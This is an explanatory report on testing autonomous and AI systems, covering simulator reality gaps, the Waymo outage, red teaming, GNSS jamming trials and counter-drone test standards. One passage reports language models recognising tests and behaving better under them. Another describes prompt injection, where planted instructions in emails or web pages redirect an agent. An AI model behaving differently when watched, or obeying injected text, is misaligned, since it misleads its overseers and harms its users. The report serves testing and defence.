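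If a simulator always makes stopping distances 10% too short, engineers can correct for it. An error that changes with the conditions is harder to correct. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes such an error in the US Army's virtual tests of driverless supply trucks. The game engine used for the tests does not model airborne particles well, so its simulated lidar usually performs better in bad weather than real lidar. A test in simulated fog would therefore overstate the truck's performance in the conditions where lidar is weakest.

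The Army's remedy was a separate, physics-based lidar model. Engineers validated it first against the manufacturer's specifications, then against laboratory measurements, and finally against the real sensor outdoors, starting in clear weather and moving on to rain, fog, snow and dust. The model may need to be adjusted again after an update to the sensor's built-in software.

The Department of Defense also recommends running the system's actual software in the simulator where practical. This can be slow, because some decision software works properly only in real time, and speeding up the clock might change the decisions under test. In real time, 10,000 two-minute flights would take one computer two weeks.

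### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

A simulator that is less demanding than real conditions hides failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that never happen outside it, and engineers waste time on these false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, uses the terms "false confidence" and "false alarms" for these two problems.

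An experiment with a small model car on indoor tracks produced both errors. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other used lidar to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. Each system drove the same courses in full simulation, in full reality and in two setups that combined real and simulated elements. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, a real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the car used its real sensors, and software added virtual objects to their data.

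Mixed reality depends on keeping the real and virtual worlds aligned. Cameras around the room measured the car's position about 100 times a second, and the simulator put a virtual car in the same place. The simulator drew the virtual objects as they would look from there, and software laid them over the real camera image. For lidar, the software kept the nearer of the real and virtual distances at each point, so a virtual box could hide the real wall behind it. The driving system then chose a command, the real car moved, and the cycle repeated. The whole cycle had to keep up with a camera that took a picture every 50 milliseconds. Delays matter more at higher speeds. For a parcel drone flying at 15 metres per second, a lag of a tenth of a second would put a virtual helicopter 1.5 metres out of place.

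The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road. On an easier course, neither system failed in any arrangement.

| System and course | Reality | Full simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
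| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the camera system, the simulator overstated failures on one course and understated them on the other, so no single correction would fix both errors. The team traced the lidar system's failures to perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation.

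The simulated car also turned too sharply. Its turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The researchers suspect that whoever calibrated the simulator used right turns. Validating it on right turns alone would have revealed the 0.16-metre error but missed the 0.81-metre error on left turns.

The mixed-reality tests matched the real failure count every time, which is encouraging, but there were few runs. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 16% and 84%. The tests also used a model car, so they do not show that the method works for full-size vehicles.

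Research on the gap between simulated and real tests seldom measures whether the two give the same safety result. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 107 of the 235 studies compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A more realistic camera image is useful, but it does not show that a car that passes in simulation will pass on a track. The researchers also point out that labels such as "vehicle in the loop" do not specify which parts of a test are real. A buyer should therefore ask separately whether the surroundings, other road users, sensors, positioning, vehicle motion and control computer are real or simulated.

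In an Army demonstration in December 2021, a person drove a virtual lead truck around a digital copy of a test track, and a real truck followed it on a roadway simulator, a kind of treadmill for vehicles. The testers had turned off the real truck's sensors and were feeding it simulated data. When they put a virtual deer in its way, the truck stopped. The demonstration is good evidence that the truck brakes when its software detects an obstacle, but it did not test whether the truck's lidar can detect a deer.

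Virtual tests can still save a lot of live testing. Bergin and colleagues cite a study of an earlier system, which estimated that 2.5 hours of virtual testing, at a fiftieth of the cost, would have revealed what took eight to ten weeks to find on the track.

### Changes in the software and the people

The third premise, that the fielded version is the tested one, fails more easily for software than for machinery. The National Academies report notes that a model's performance can change significantly with every update. Most of the models it considered did not learn in the field, so they stayed the same between updates, but after retraining one, testers have to repeat the earlier tests. Maps and settings matter as well. If the depot fields the tested software with a new map that puts the motorway 20 metres from its true position, the test results no longer apply. (Rules on retesting after changes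 belong with certification.)

Operators also behave differently in the field. During a trial, the remote operator knows that something is about to happen, and an engineer may be standing nearby. A year later, the same operator may be watching several drones at the end of a night shift. Testers can reduce the difference by using ordinary staff on ordinary shifts and by not announcing the demands. They will find it harder to reproduce the workload of a day when many systems need help at once.

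### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When the software is uncertain, the car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for confirmation that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

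Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

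SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars affected the city's emergency services during the power cut. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others hindered the response to two fires. The agency identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It concedes that it cannot fully separate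 the cars' effects from those of the power cut in its records, but it also thinks busy staff left many incidents unreported.

Each car did roughly what its designers intended. By Waymo's count, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so a single car would very probably have passed a test at a single dark signal. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

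A fallback can pass a small trial and still fail when many cars in a fleet need it at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles. Suppose that all 70 are free and that each request takes 30 seconds, which is an invented figure. If up to 70 cars ask at the same moment, they all get answers after 30 seconds. If 800 cars ask, the last one waits six minutes, and it may need to ask again at the next dark traffic signal. A trial with 50 cars would not reveal this delay, because there would be an assistant free for every car.

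On a normal day, cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. If each of 800 cars needed help 1% of the time, about eight would need it at any given moment, and the chance of more than 70 would be negligible. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to need help at once. It can also disrupt the operator. Waymo's facilities lost power too, which is why it had begun recalling cars to the depot at about 3 pm. Smith also noticed stopped robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that this may be hard to resolve if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent.

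A better test would put the whole service under load. Testers could send the remote centre requests from 800 simulated cars while real assistants answer them, record the longest wait, and add cars until the wait becomes unacceptable. They could then repeat the test with a third of the assistants offline. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, tabletop exercises, and road exercises when a public agency requests them. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman goes further and says regulators should demand some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations.

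Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but cars will also cross more dark intersections without a human check. A test of the change should measure unsafe crossings as well as delays.

Fixing one shared cause of failure does not remove the others. Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In Wuhan, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once on 31 March, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. China suspended new permits for autonomous driving a few weeks later (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). While the investigation continued, police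 attributed the Wuhan stoppage to a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). That phrase is too vague to show which test would have caught the fault, but any operator can rehearse a fleet-wide stop.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's emissions software is the clearest violation of the last premise. In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The software could recognise a test by monitoring the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

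Researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the Volkswagens' excess emissions, because they would have passed every time.

A system can also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Suppose the parcel drone has a test mode that switches off its delivery camera to free computing power for recording data. The cut-off may then react in 0.3 seconds on the range but take one second during deliveries. To find such differences, testers can remove the signs of a test one at a time, for example by turning off the test mode, launching from an unfamiliar place and measuring only with instruments outside the drone.

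Language models make it harder to tell whether testbed results will hold in the field, because they can pick up signs of a test that nobody meant to include. In experiments since 2025, leading models shown records of tests and of ordinary use could tell which was which much better than chance. Models have also written in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test, and in some experiments they behaved better when they wrote this. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, bad behaviour sometimes became more common. This suggests that recognising a test can cause some of the good behaviour, although the size of the effect varies between models and tests.

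Test results can be distorted even if a system recognises only some tests. Suppose a software agent leaks confidential data in 0.1% of tasks when it recognises a test and in 2% when it does not. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a leak rate of about 0.5%, but the rate in service will be 2%.

Testers respond partly by making tests more realistic. They build scenarios from records of real work, replace obviously invented names and suspiciously tidy files, and ask another model which details look artificial. They also search the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. This comparison is imperfect because an agent can recognise a test without writing that it has. Testers can also suppress the internal signs of recognition, which avoids relying on what the agent writes but requires access to the model's internals and may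 change other behaviour.

With the users' permission, testers can also recreate tasks in the sandbox that the agent has already performed in service, and compare how often it breaks a rule in each setting. If it leaks data in 20 of 1,000 real tasks but in only 5 of the recreated ones, the sandbox test underestimates the leak rate by a factor of about four.

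## Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

A failure rate measured on the test range can be a poor guide to an attack even if it holds exactly in the field, because an attacker chooses the demands. Suppose the parcel drone's cut-off has a flaw triggered by only one in a million patterns of satellite signals. The 2,995 random strays in the earlier test would have about a 0.3% chance of including that pattern, and the flaw would hardly matter in ordinary service. But a thief who discovers the pattern can transmit it every evening. This thief is an adaptive attacker, an opponent who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

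### Average and worst cases

Suppose there are 100 ways to attack the drone, and a defence always stops 99 of them but never stops the hundredth. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of attacks that use method *i*, and *f*ᵢ the chance that method *i* gets through. Then

average failure rate = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*₁₀₀*f*₁₀₀

worst-case failure rate = the largest of *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*₁₀₀

Suppose a defence stops 99 of 100 attack methods but always fails against the hundredth. If attackers use all the methods equally often, 1% of attacks succeed on average, and random trials estimate this average. But an attacker who adapts can use only the hundredth method, which raises the success rate to the worst case of 100%.

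The table compares this defence with another that lets every method through 3% of the time.

| Situation | Stops 99 of 100 methods | Stops every method 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One attack with a random method | 1% chance of success | 3% |
| One attack by someone who knows the best method | 100% | 3% |
| 20 attempts with different methods, by someone who knows nothing | 20% chance of at least one success | 46% |
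| 1,000 attempts by someone who repeats whatever works | About 950 successes on average | 30 |

In random trials, the first defence looks three times as good as the second. It is also the better choice against a newcomer who can make only 20 attempts. But it is almost worthless against an attacker who can keep searching until an attack works and then repeat it. To choose between the two, the depot needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make, and the expense and risk of each one. Attempts on real deliveries may alert the police, but a thief who buys a drone of the same model can practise on it in private.

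### Describing the attacker

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a defence has to withstand. It should cover at least the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. For the parcel drone, it might read:

- Goal: bring a drone down in a particular street and take the parcel.
- Access: a radio transmitter near the route, but no entry to the depot or its computers.
- Knowledge: the manual and a drone of the same model, but not the source code.
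- Budget: $3,000 of equipment, four weeks of work and 20 attempts on real deliveries.

Changing one assumption about the attacker can change the whole test. For example, if the attacker might be a depot employee, encrypting the command link may no longer help, because the employee may have the key.

Testers often get more knowledge than the attacker has in the threat model, because secrets leak and testers would need time to rediscover them. A defence passes a harder test if it withstands testers who have its source code. But a successful attack by testers with full access is less clear evidence of what a real attacker could do. DARPA makes this point about military AI in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), noting that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can inspect the AI's inner workings, and that the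 same attacks may work less well in a military operation.

One solution is to repeat the test with testers who know different amounts about the system. If testers with the source code bring the drone down in two days, and testers without it still haven't after four weeks, the depot learns that its defence depends on keeping the code secret.

The Department of Defense warns that a test's assumptions about an adversary may not fully represent real threats. Its manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (DoDM 5000.99, 2024) requires testers to use the latest intelligence on those threats. Intelligence is most useful for equipment that an adversary already has, and less useful for attacks invented after the drone enters service.

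### Designing the test

A red team is a group authorised to imitate an attacker. It should not report to the people who built the defence, because builders tend to test the attacks they had in mind and have a reason to stop once the defence passes.

The red team has to design its attacks for the particular defence. The drone's input manager, for example, catches sudden jumps in position but can miss a slow drift. A team that has read the design will use a drift of 1 metre per second, which puts the drone 60 metres off course in a minute. If the team instead replays a standard list of spoofing attacks, all with sudden jumps, it will conclude that the drone is safe.

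When engineers repair the flaw, the red team should replay the old attack and then try to adapt it. Suppose the repaired software rejects any drift above 0.4 metres per second. The old attack now fails, but a drift just below the limit produces the same error in about 150 seconds. The repair still helps, because a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 2,250 metres during the new attack instead of 900, so the thief needs a more powerful transmitter or a way to follow it. Testers also have to count false activations again, because the stricter limit may reject genuine positions on windy days.

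This is why the effort an attack took and the harm it did are more useful results than a pass rate. A pass rate of 97% depends on which attacks the team happened to try. A test of effort and harm might instead find that two testers with the source code and $3,000 of equipment took nine days to find a working attack, and then brought down 18 of 20 drones within 30 metres of a chosen spot. The depot can compare that result with its threat model.

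The red team also needs permission to attack the whole system. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models interact with users and their surroundings. A thief may find it easier to phone the depot and talk someone into changing a delivery address than to interfere with the drone's navigation.

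### What the Pentagon requires

The survivability manual contains much of this design. It calls for cooperative tests, such as penetration tests, and for adversarial tests with trained operators under realistic conditions. Testers must assess whether a system can prevent an attack, limit its effects and recover, and must verify repairs. Programmes must repeat the cooperative tests for each acquisition decision, but whether they must repeat the adversarial tests depends on how the Pentagon is buying the system.

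A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or DoDM 5000.101, covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Hidden data make it harder for developers to tune a system to its test. But the data do not react to the system, so they cannot replace a red team.

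The companion manual is weaker on attacks. It states that tests of an AI model "may include" performance under adversarial attack, but does not require this. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a drone whose flight controller was trained by trial and error, or a software agent built on a language model.

Both manuals took effect on 9 December 2024. They remain on the Pentagon's directives website, and neither appears to have been cancelled or replaced.

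### Jamming and spoofing on Andøya

Most countries allow deliberate interference with satellite navigation only in exceptional circumstances, so developers have few chances to test against it outdoors. Norwegian government agencies offer that chance at Jammertest, an annual test week around the village of Bleik on the Arctic island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the interference. About 360 people from 120 organisations took part in 2025, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025).

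In the tests described in *Jammertest* (2026), the organisers jam receivers by transmitting a steady tone, noise across a band of frequencies, or a signal that sweeps through the band. They also use small jammers that anyone can buy online, including some that plug into a car's cigarette lighter. For meaconing, they rebroadcast genuine satellite signals from antennas on the far side of a mountain ridge, which can make a receiver calculate the wrong position.

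They also transmit two kinds of spoofing signal. Coherent spoofing matches the real signals so closely that a receiver treats the false signals as a continuation of the real ones. Incoherent spoofing presents a different set of satellites and is easier to detect. Some tests involve moving vehicles, and the organisers jam aeroplanes, helicopters and drones during instrument approaches at the local airport.

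In the European Space Agency article *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, a Norwegian Air Ambulance pilot says that jamming makes the aircraft's systems "go black". The pilot considers spoofing worse because it moves the displayed position. TechSpot describes a similar danger for power grids and mobile networks that get their time from satellites. An unnoticed spoofing attack could keep feeding them bad data instead of forcing them onto their backup clocks. A test therefore has to record both the receiver's position error and whether it raises an alarm.

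Participants bring their own equipment and make their own measurements. The organisers supply reference positions and times, and afterwards a log of every transmission, so that participants can match each error to its cause. In one of its 2024 tests, ESA began with only genuine signals, added a one-watt jamming signal, switched it off, and started spoofing a few minutes later. The pause lets testers check whether a receiver recovers from jamming before the spoofing starts.

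Few findings are public, because the organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses and leave participants to publish their own results. The receiver manufacturer u-blox reported that its ZED-X20P kept a stable position in every partial-band jamming test in 2025. It attributed small variations during movement to the reference system, not the receiver. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer, and partial-band jamming leaves some frequencies clear. Companies whose receivers failed have less reason to publish, so the published results probably make receivers look better than they are.

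u-blox's *Jammertest 2026* gives the dates of the latest edition as 14 to 18 September, and no overall results appear to be public. A two-year project that began the same month, ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*, will record the interference at Jammertest, because developers have no easy way to obtain genuine, well-documented recordings.

The organisers want "survived Jammertest" to become a selling point, and they present the event as an alternative to strict regulation. Its main strength is that a company can repair a receiver and retest it against the same interference the next year. However, the organisers publish their test catalogue, so a manufacturer can prepare for the signals in it. They add tests each year, partly at participants' request, but a real attacker could change a signal within minutes of seeing it fail. Surviving Jammertest is therefore good evidence that a receiver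 can resist known interference, and weaker evidence that it can resist an attacker who adapts.

### DARPA's red team for military AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to build a red team that adapts. Its SABER programme aims to develop a repeatable process, with tools and methods that later teams can use. The programme's web page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown, because nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks on AI in operational settings. In an earlier trial, in late 2023, Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles, according to Cooper (2024) in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*.

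DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for bids, describes two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at tasks such as reconnaissance. The red team can place misleading objects in the surroundings, interfere with sensors, break into computers or corrupt training data. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model".

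DARPA gives the red team no passwords, hidden entry points or copies of the AI model in advance. But it plans to vary how much the team knows about the system to measure the effect, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

The call for bids gives the example of an attacker who gets into the stored training data and could make a vehicle's perception worse in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. More trials on those ranges would only add to testers' false confidence. Testers would have to find out who can alter the training data, and drive the vehicle in places that an attacker could not have predicted.

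DARPA scores the red team by a single number:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the *θ* weights add up to 1. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so *P* is 0.5, while *T* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.4. With equal weights, the score is 2. DARPA wants the last experiment in each exercise to score 40% higher than the first. The team could do that by reducing *T* to 0.35 and *C* to 0.22, without slowing the vehicle any further. A faster, cheaper attack is more dangerous, but a commander deciding whether to use the vehicle would need to see the three numbers separately.

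SABER also leaves out attacks that bypass the AI, such as taking direct control of the steering. That is reasonable for research on AI, but a real attacker would choose the easiest attack, so a vehicle that did well in SABER might still be easy to stop.

The programme is under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May. According to HigherGov (2026), a contracts database, BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the whole programme follows those dates, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by early December.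 DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

### Prompt injection

SABER covers AI that interprets sensor data, not generative AI. A central threat to software agents built on language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's instructions.

To test a defence, engineers give the agent ordinary tasks in a sandbox with dummy accounts and plant hostile instructions in the material it reads. They then check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a dummy file to an outside address. They should check this in the accounts rather than rely on the agent's summary, which may be wrong. They also need to run the same tasks without an attack, because a defence that blocks every email containing an instruction would stop many injections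 but make the agent useless for office work.

The attacker's budget matters even more here than for the drone, because an extra attempt costs almost nothing. If a defence stops 98% of injections and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success. At the same rate, if 10,000 agents each read the same hostile page once, about 200 will follow its injected instructions. Testers should therefore report the attacker's chance of success within a given number of attempts, separately for each goal the attacker might have.

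In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adapted attacks to defeat 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A low success rate on a fixed list of old injections is therefore a poor reason to trust an agent with confidential files. The red team needs to know how the defence works and have time to change its attacks. Testers should also assume that some injection will eventually succeed, and measure how much damage the agent could do with the permissions it has.

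### Whether a red team can certify a defence

A common objection to red-teaming is that it can find flaws but never certify their absence. The zero-failure rule shows how serious this limitation is. If each red team has the attacker's full budget, it counts as one trial. If a single team attacks and fails, the depot can claim at 95% confidence only that a similar attacker would fail at least 5% of the time. To raise that figure to 95%, it would need 59 teams in a row to fail. Even that claim would assume that the teams think independently and are as skilled as real attackers.

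Two teams can roughly estimate how many weaknesses they have missed. If one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

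Formal verification is the most direct answer to an attacker who adapts, because it can prove that a whole class of attacks will fail. The Department of Defense explains that formal verification aims to analyse every possible state of a system, whereas testing only samples them. Suppose a small program takes the recipient of a payment from the user's request before the agent reads any web page, and then refuses to pay anyone else. A proof that the program works would cover every injected text, including those nobody has thought of. But an injection could still make the agent pay the right shop for the wrong goods.

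Such a guarantee holds only within its threat model. A proof that nobody can forge commands to the drone without the key does not help if a thief spoofs the satellite signals instead. The Department of Defense notes that formal verification becomes expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. A red team is still useful after a proof but should spend its time testing the proof's assumptions.

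A certificate can also state how much effort an attack would take, instead of claiming that a defence has no flaws. Manufacturers of safes do this when they state how many minutes a safe resists skilled people with particular tools. If finding a way to bring down parcel drones takes $40,000 of expert work and a typical parcel is worth $100, a thief would have to steal 400 parcels to break even. This reasoning fails if the thief sells the method, because the next thief pays only for the method and a transmitter. The certificate therefore has to set a minimum cost for repeating an attack as well as for inventing it. Such minimums deter thieves better than they deter a hostile state, which may not care about profit.

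Attacks also tend to get cheaper over time. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes the goal of building a software agent that automatically recommends effective attacks on a given system. Attackers could use similar tools, and a defence that cost $40,000 to break last year might cost $4,000 to break next year.

Every red-team result should therefore have an expiry date. The survivability manual already requires programmes to plan how they will re-evaluate a system as it and the threats change, and the Department of Defense recommends continued red-teaming after fielding. New software, a published attack or a sharp fall in the price of equipment should also trigger a retest, because any of these could make a result out of date before it expires. An expiry date limits how long people rely on a mistaken result, but it does not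 make the result more likely to be right.

For a narrow property that engineers can state exactly, a proof deserves more weight than any number of failed attacks. For everything else, it is reasonable to accept a defence for a limited time if it has withstood a stated amount of attack effort and the harm from one successful attack would be bearable. If one successful attack would be catastrophic, a red team's failure to find one is too weak a reason to field the system, and the designers should reduce what a successful attacker could do with the system.

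## Testing systems that detect and stop hostile drones

Counter-drone systems also face attackers who adapt, and their two jobs, detecting drones and stopping them, need separate tests. Detection depends on sensors and software, much like perception in a driverless car. Stopping a drone means deliberately interfering with an aircraft, possibly above a crowd, so even a successful attempt can hurt people.

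### From detection to defeat

Suppose a smuggler uses a drone to fly drugs towards a prison. The prison's counter-drone system first has to detect the drone, meaning that a sensor reacts to it. The system then tracks the drone, recording its position at least once a second, and identifies it, ideally including its model and load. Finally, the system or a guard defeats the drone by jamming, capturing or destroying it.

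Identifying a drone, deciding to stop it and jamming it all take time. Suppose a drone flies towards a fenced site at 20 metres per second and the system detects it 1,200 metres from the fence, which gives the guards 60 seconds. If the system needs 20 seconds to track and identify the drone, a guard needs 15 to decide, and the jammer needs 10 to take effect, the drone stops after 900 metres, 300 metres short of the fence. If a row of houses delays detection until the drone is 800 metres away, the same response stops it 100 metres inside the fence. Testers therefore need to record how long each stage takes as well as the final result.

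De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, surveyed 144 systems to find out which sensors they use:

| Sensor | Share of systems | What it picks up | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency monitor | 64% | Signals between drone and pilot | Drones that transmit nothing, and cities full of other signals |
| Radar | 55% | Radio waves reflected by the drone | Very small drones, heavy rain, interference |
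| Ordinary camera | 47% | The drone's image | Darkness, haze and fog |
| Thermal camera | 35% | Heat from motors and batteries | Heavy rain, dense fog, hot weather |
| Microphones | 10% | The sound of the rotors | Wind and traffic noise, and distances beyond a few hundred metres |
| Lidar | 4% | Reflected laser light | Fog, rain and snow |

All of these sensors would perform well in a test on a clear, quiet morning with a drone that transmits continuously. Combining sensors helps, because a radar can find a drone that isn't transmitting and point a camera at it to check that it isn't a bird. But 53% of the systems rely on a single method, usually radio monitoring or radar.

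### The European test method

Geert De Cubber, a roboticist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Janes (2023) that several companies claimed to detect 90% or 95% of drones, and that without a standard test such claims were "worthless". He led COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project to create such a test. The result is *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and usually known by its number, CWA 18150.

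CWA 18150 is a pre-standard written by a workshop of 17 organisations, including police forces, research institutes, INTERPOL and a few defence companies. CEN's national members endorsed the procedure but take no responsibility for the technical content. The method tests how well a system detects, tracks and identifies drones, but not how well it stops them. Testers treat each system as a black box and compare what it reports with what actually flew. This lets them compare a radar with a set of microphones, but it doesn't explain why either one fails.

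The method starts from ten scenarios:

| Site | Intruder | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | A hand-flown drone carrying drugs | The guards have their own drone in the air |
| Airport | A fixed-wing drone with a camera, crossing the approach path | Rain, dusk, and aeroplanes and helicopters nearby |
| Nuclear plant | A home-built drone with 3 kg of explosive | Night, and many birds |
| Government building | Three drones attacking a dignitary | Tall buildings and city radio signals |
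| Stadium | A home-built drone with a sprayer | The phones of 50,000 people |
| Outdoor concert | A home-built drone with a dazzling laser | Wind, and the organiser's camera drone |
| Political rally | A drone with a noise generator | A programmed route above city streets |
| International summit | A fixed-wing drone with explosive and shrapnel | Dust and woodland, and a launch 10 km away |
| Land border | A home-built drone dropping a 2 kg package | A misty night, low flight and very little radio contact |
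| Maritime border | A drone scouting for coastguard boats | Night, and a launch from a ship |

The scenarios cover a good range of sites, and users can add their own, but only one includes multiple hostile drones and none includes a large swarm. Some are also inconsistent. For example, the drone in the stadium scenario weighs more than 15 kg in the description but less than 4 kg in the list of parameters. A heavier drone is usually larger and easier for radar to detect, so two laboratories could follow the same scenario and get different results.

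### From a user's need to a requirement

CEN wants users to start with what they need in practice, such as enough warning to clear a prison yard. Engineers turn each need into a functional requirement, which states what the system must do, and then into one or more performance requirements that testers can measure. Users mark each requirement "shall", "should" or "may" according to its importance, and set the acceptable range.

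The detection range needed to give enough warning depends on the site. If guards need 45 seconds to clear the yard and the fastest likely drone flies at 20 metres per second, the system must raise the alarm while the drone is at least 900 metres away. But if a smuggler can launch from a car park 400 metres from the fence, the drone arrives in 20 seconds, and no sensor can give 45 seconds' warning. The prison then has to watch the car park or find a quicker way to clear the yard. Working this out before the trial may keep the prison from buying a better radar that cannot solve the problem.

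Some requirements in CWA 18150 are impossible to demonstrate, such as the requirement that a system detect all drones "with no missed detections". By the zero-failure rule, even 2,995 detections in a row support only a detection rate of at least 99.9%, at 95% confidence. A buyer would do better to require a detection rate of at least 95% at the same confidence, which takes 59 flights without a miss, and to require it separately for each important type of drone and condition.

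### Running a trial

The test site should resemble the place where the system will work. CEN says testers should describe the site's terrain, buildings, trees and sources of radio interference. They also need a weather station, a visibility detector, spectrum analysers to record radio signals, and microphones to record background noise. They can bring a falconer to test whether the system mistakes birds for drones.

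Testers measure each drone's size, weight, colour, heat, loudness and radio frequency, because different sensors respond to different properties. They use the drone's height multiplied by its diameter as a rough substitute for its radar cross-section, which measures how strongly it reflects radar. This is convenient but ignores the material, so a plastic drone and a metal one of the same size would get the same value, although the metal one reflects radar much better.

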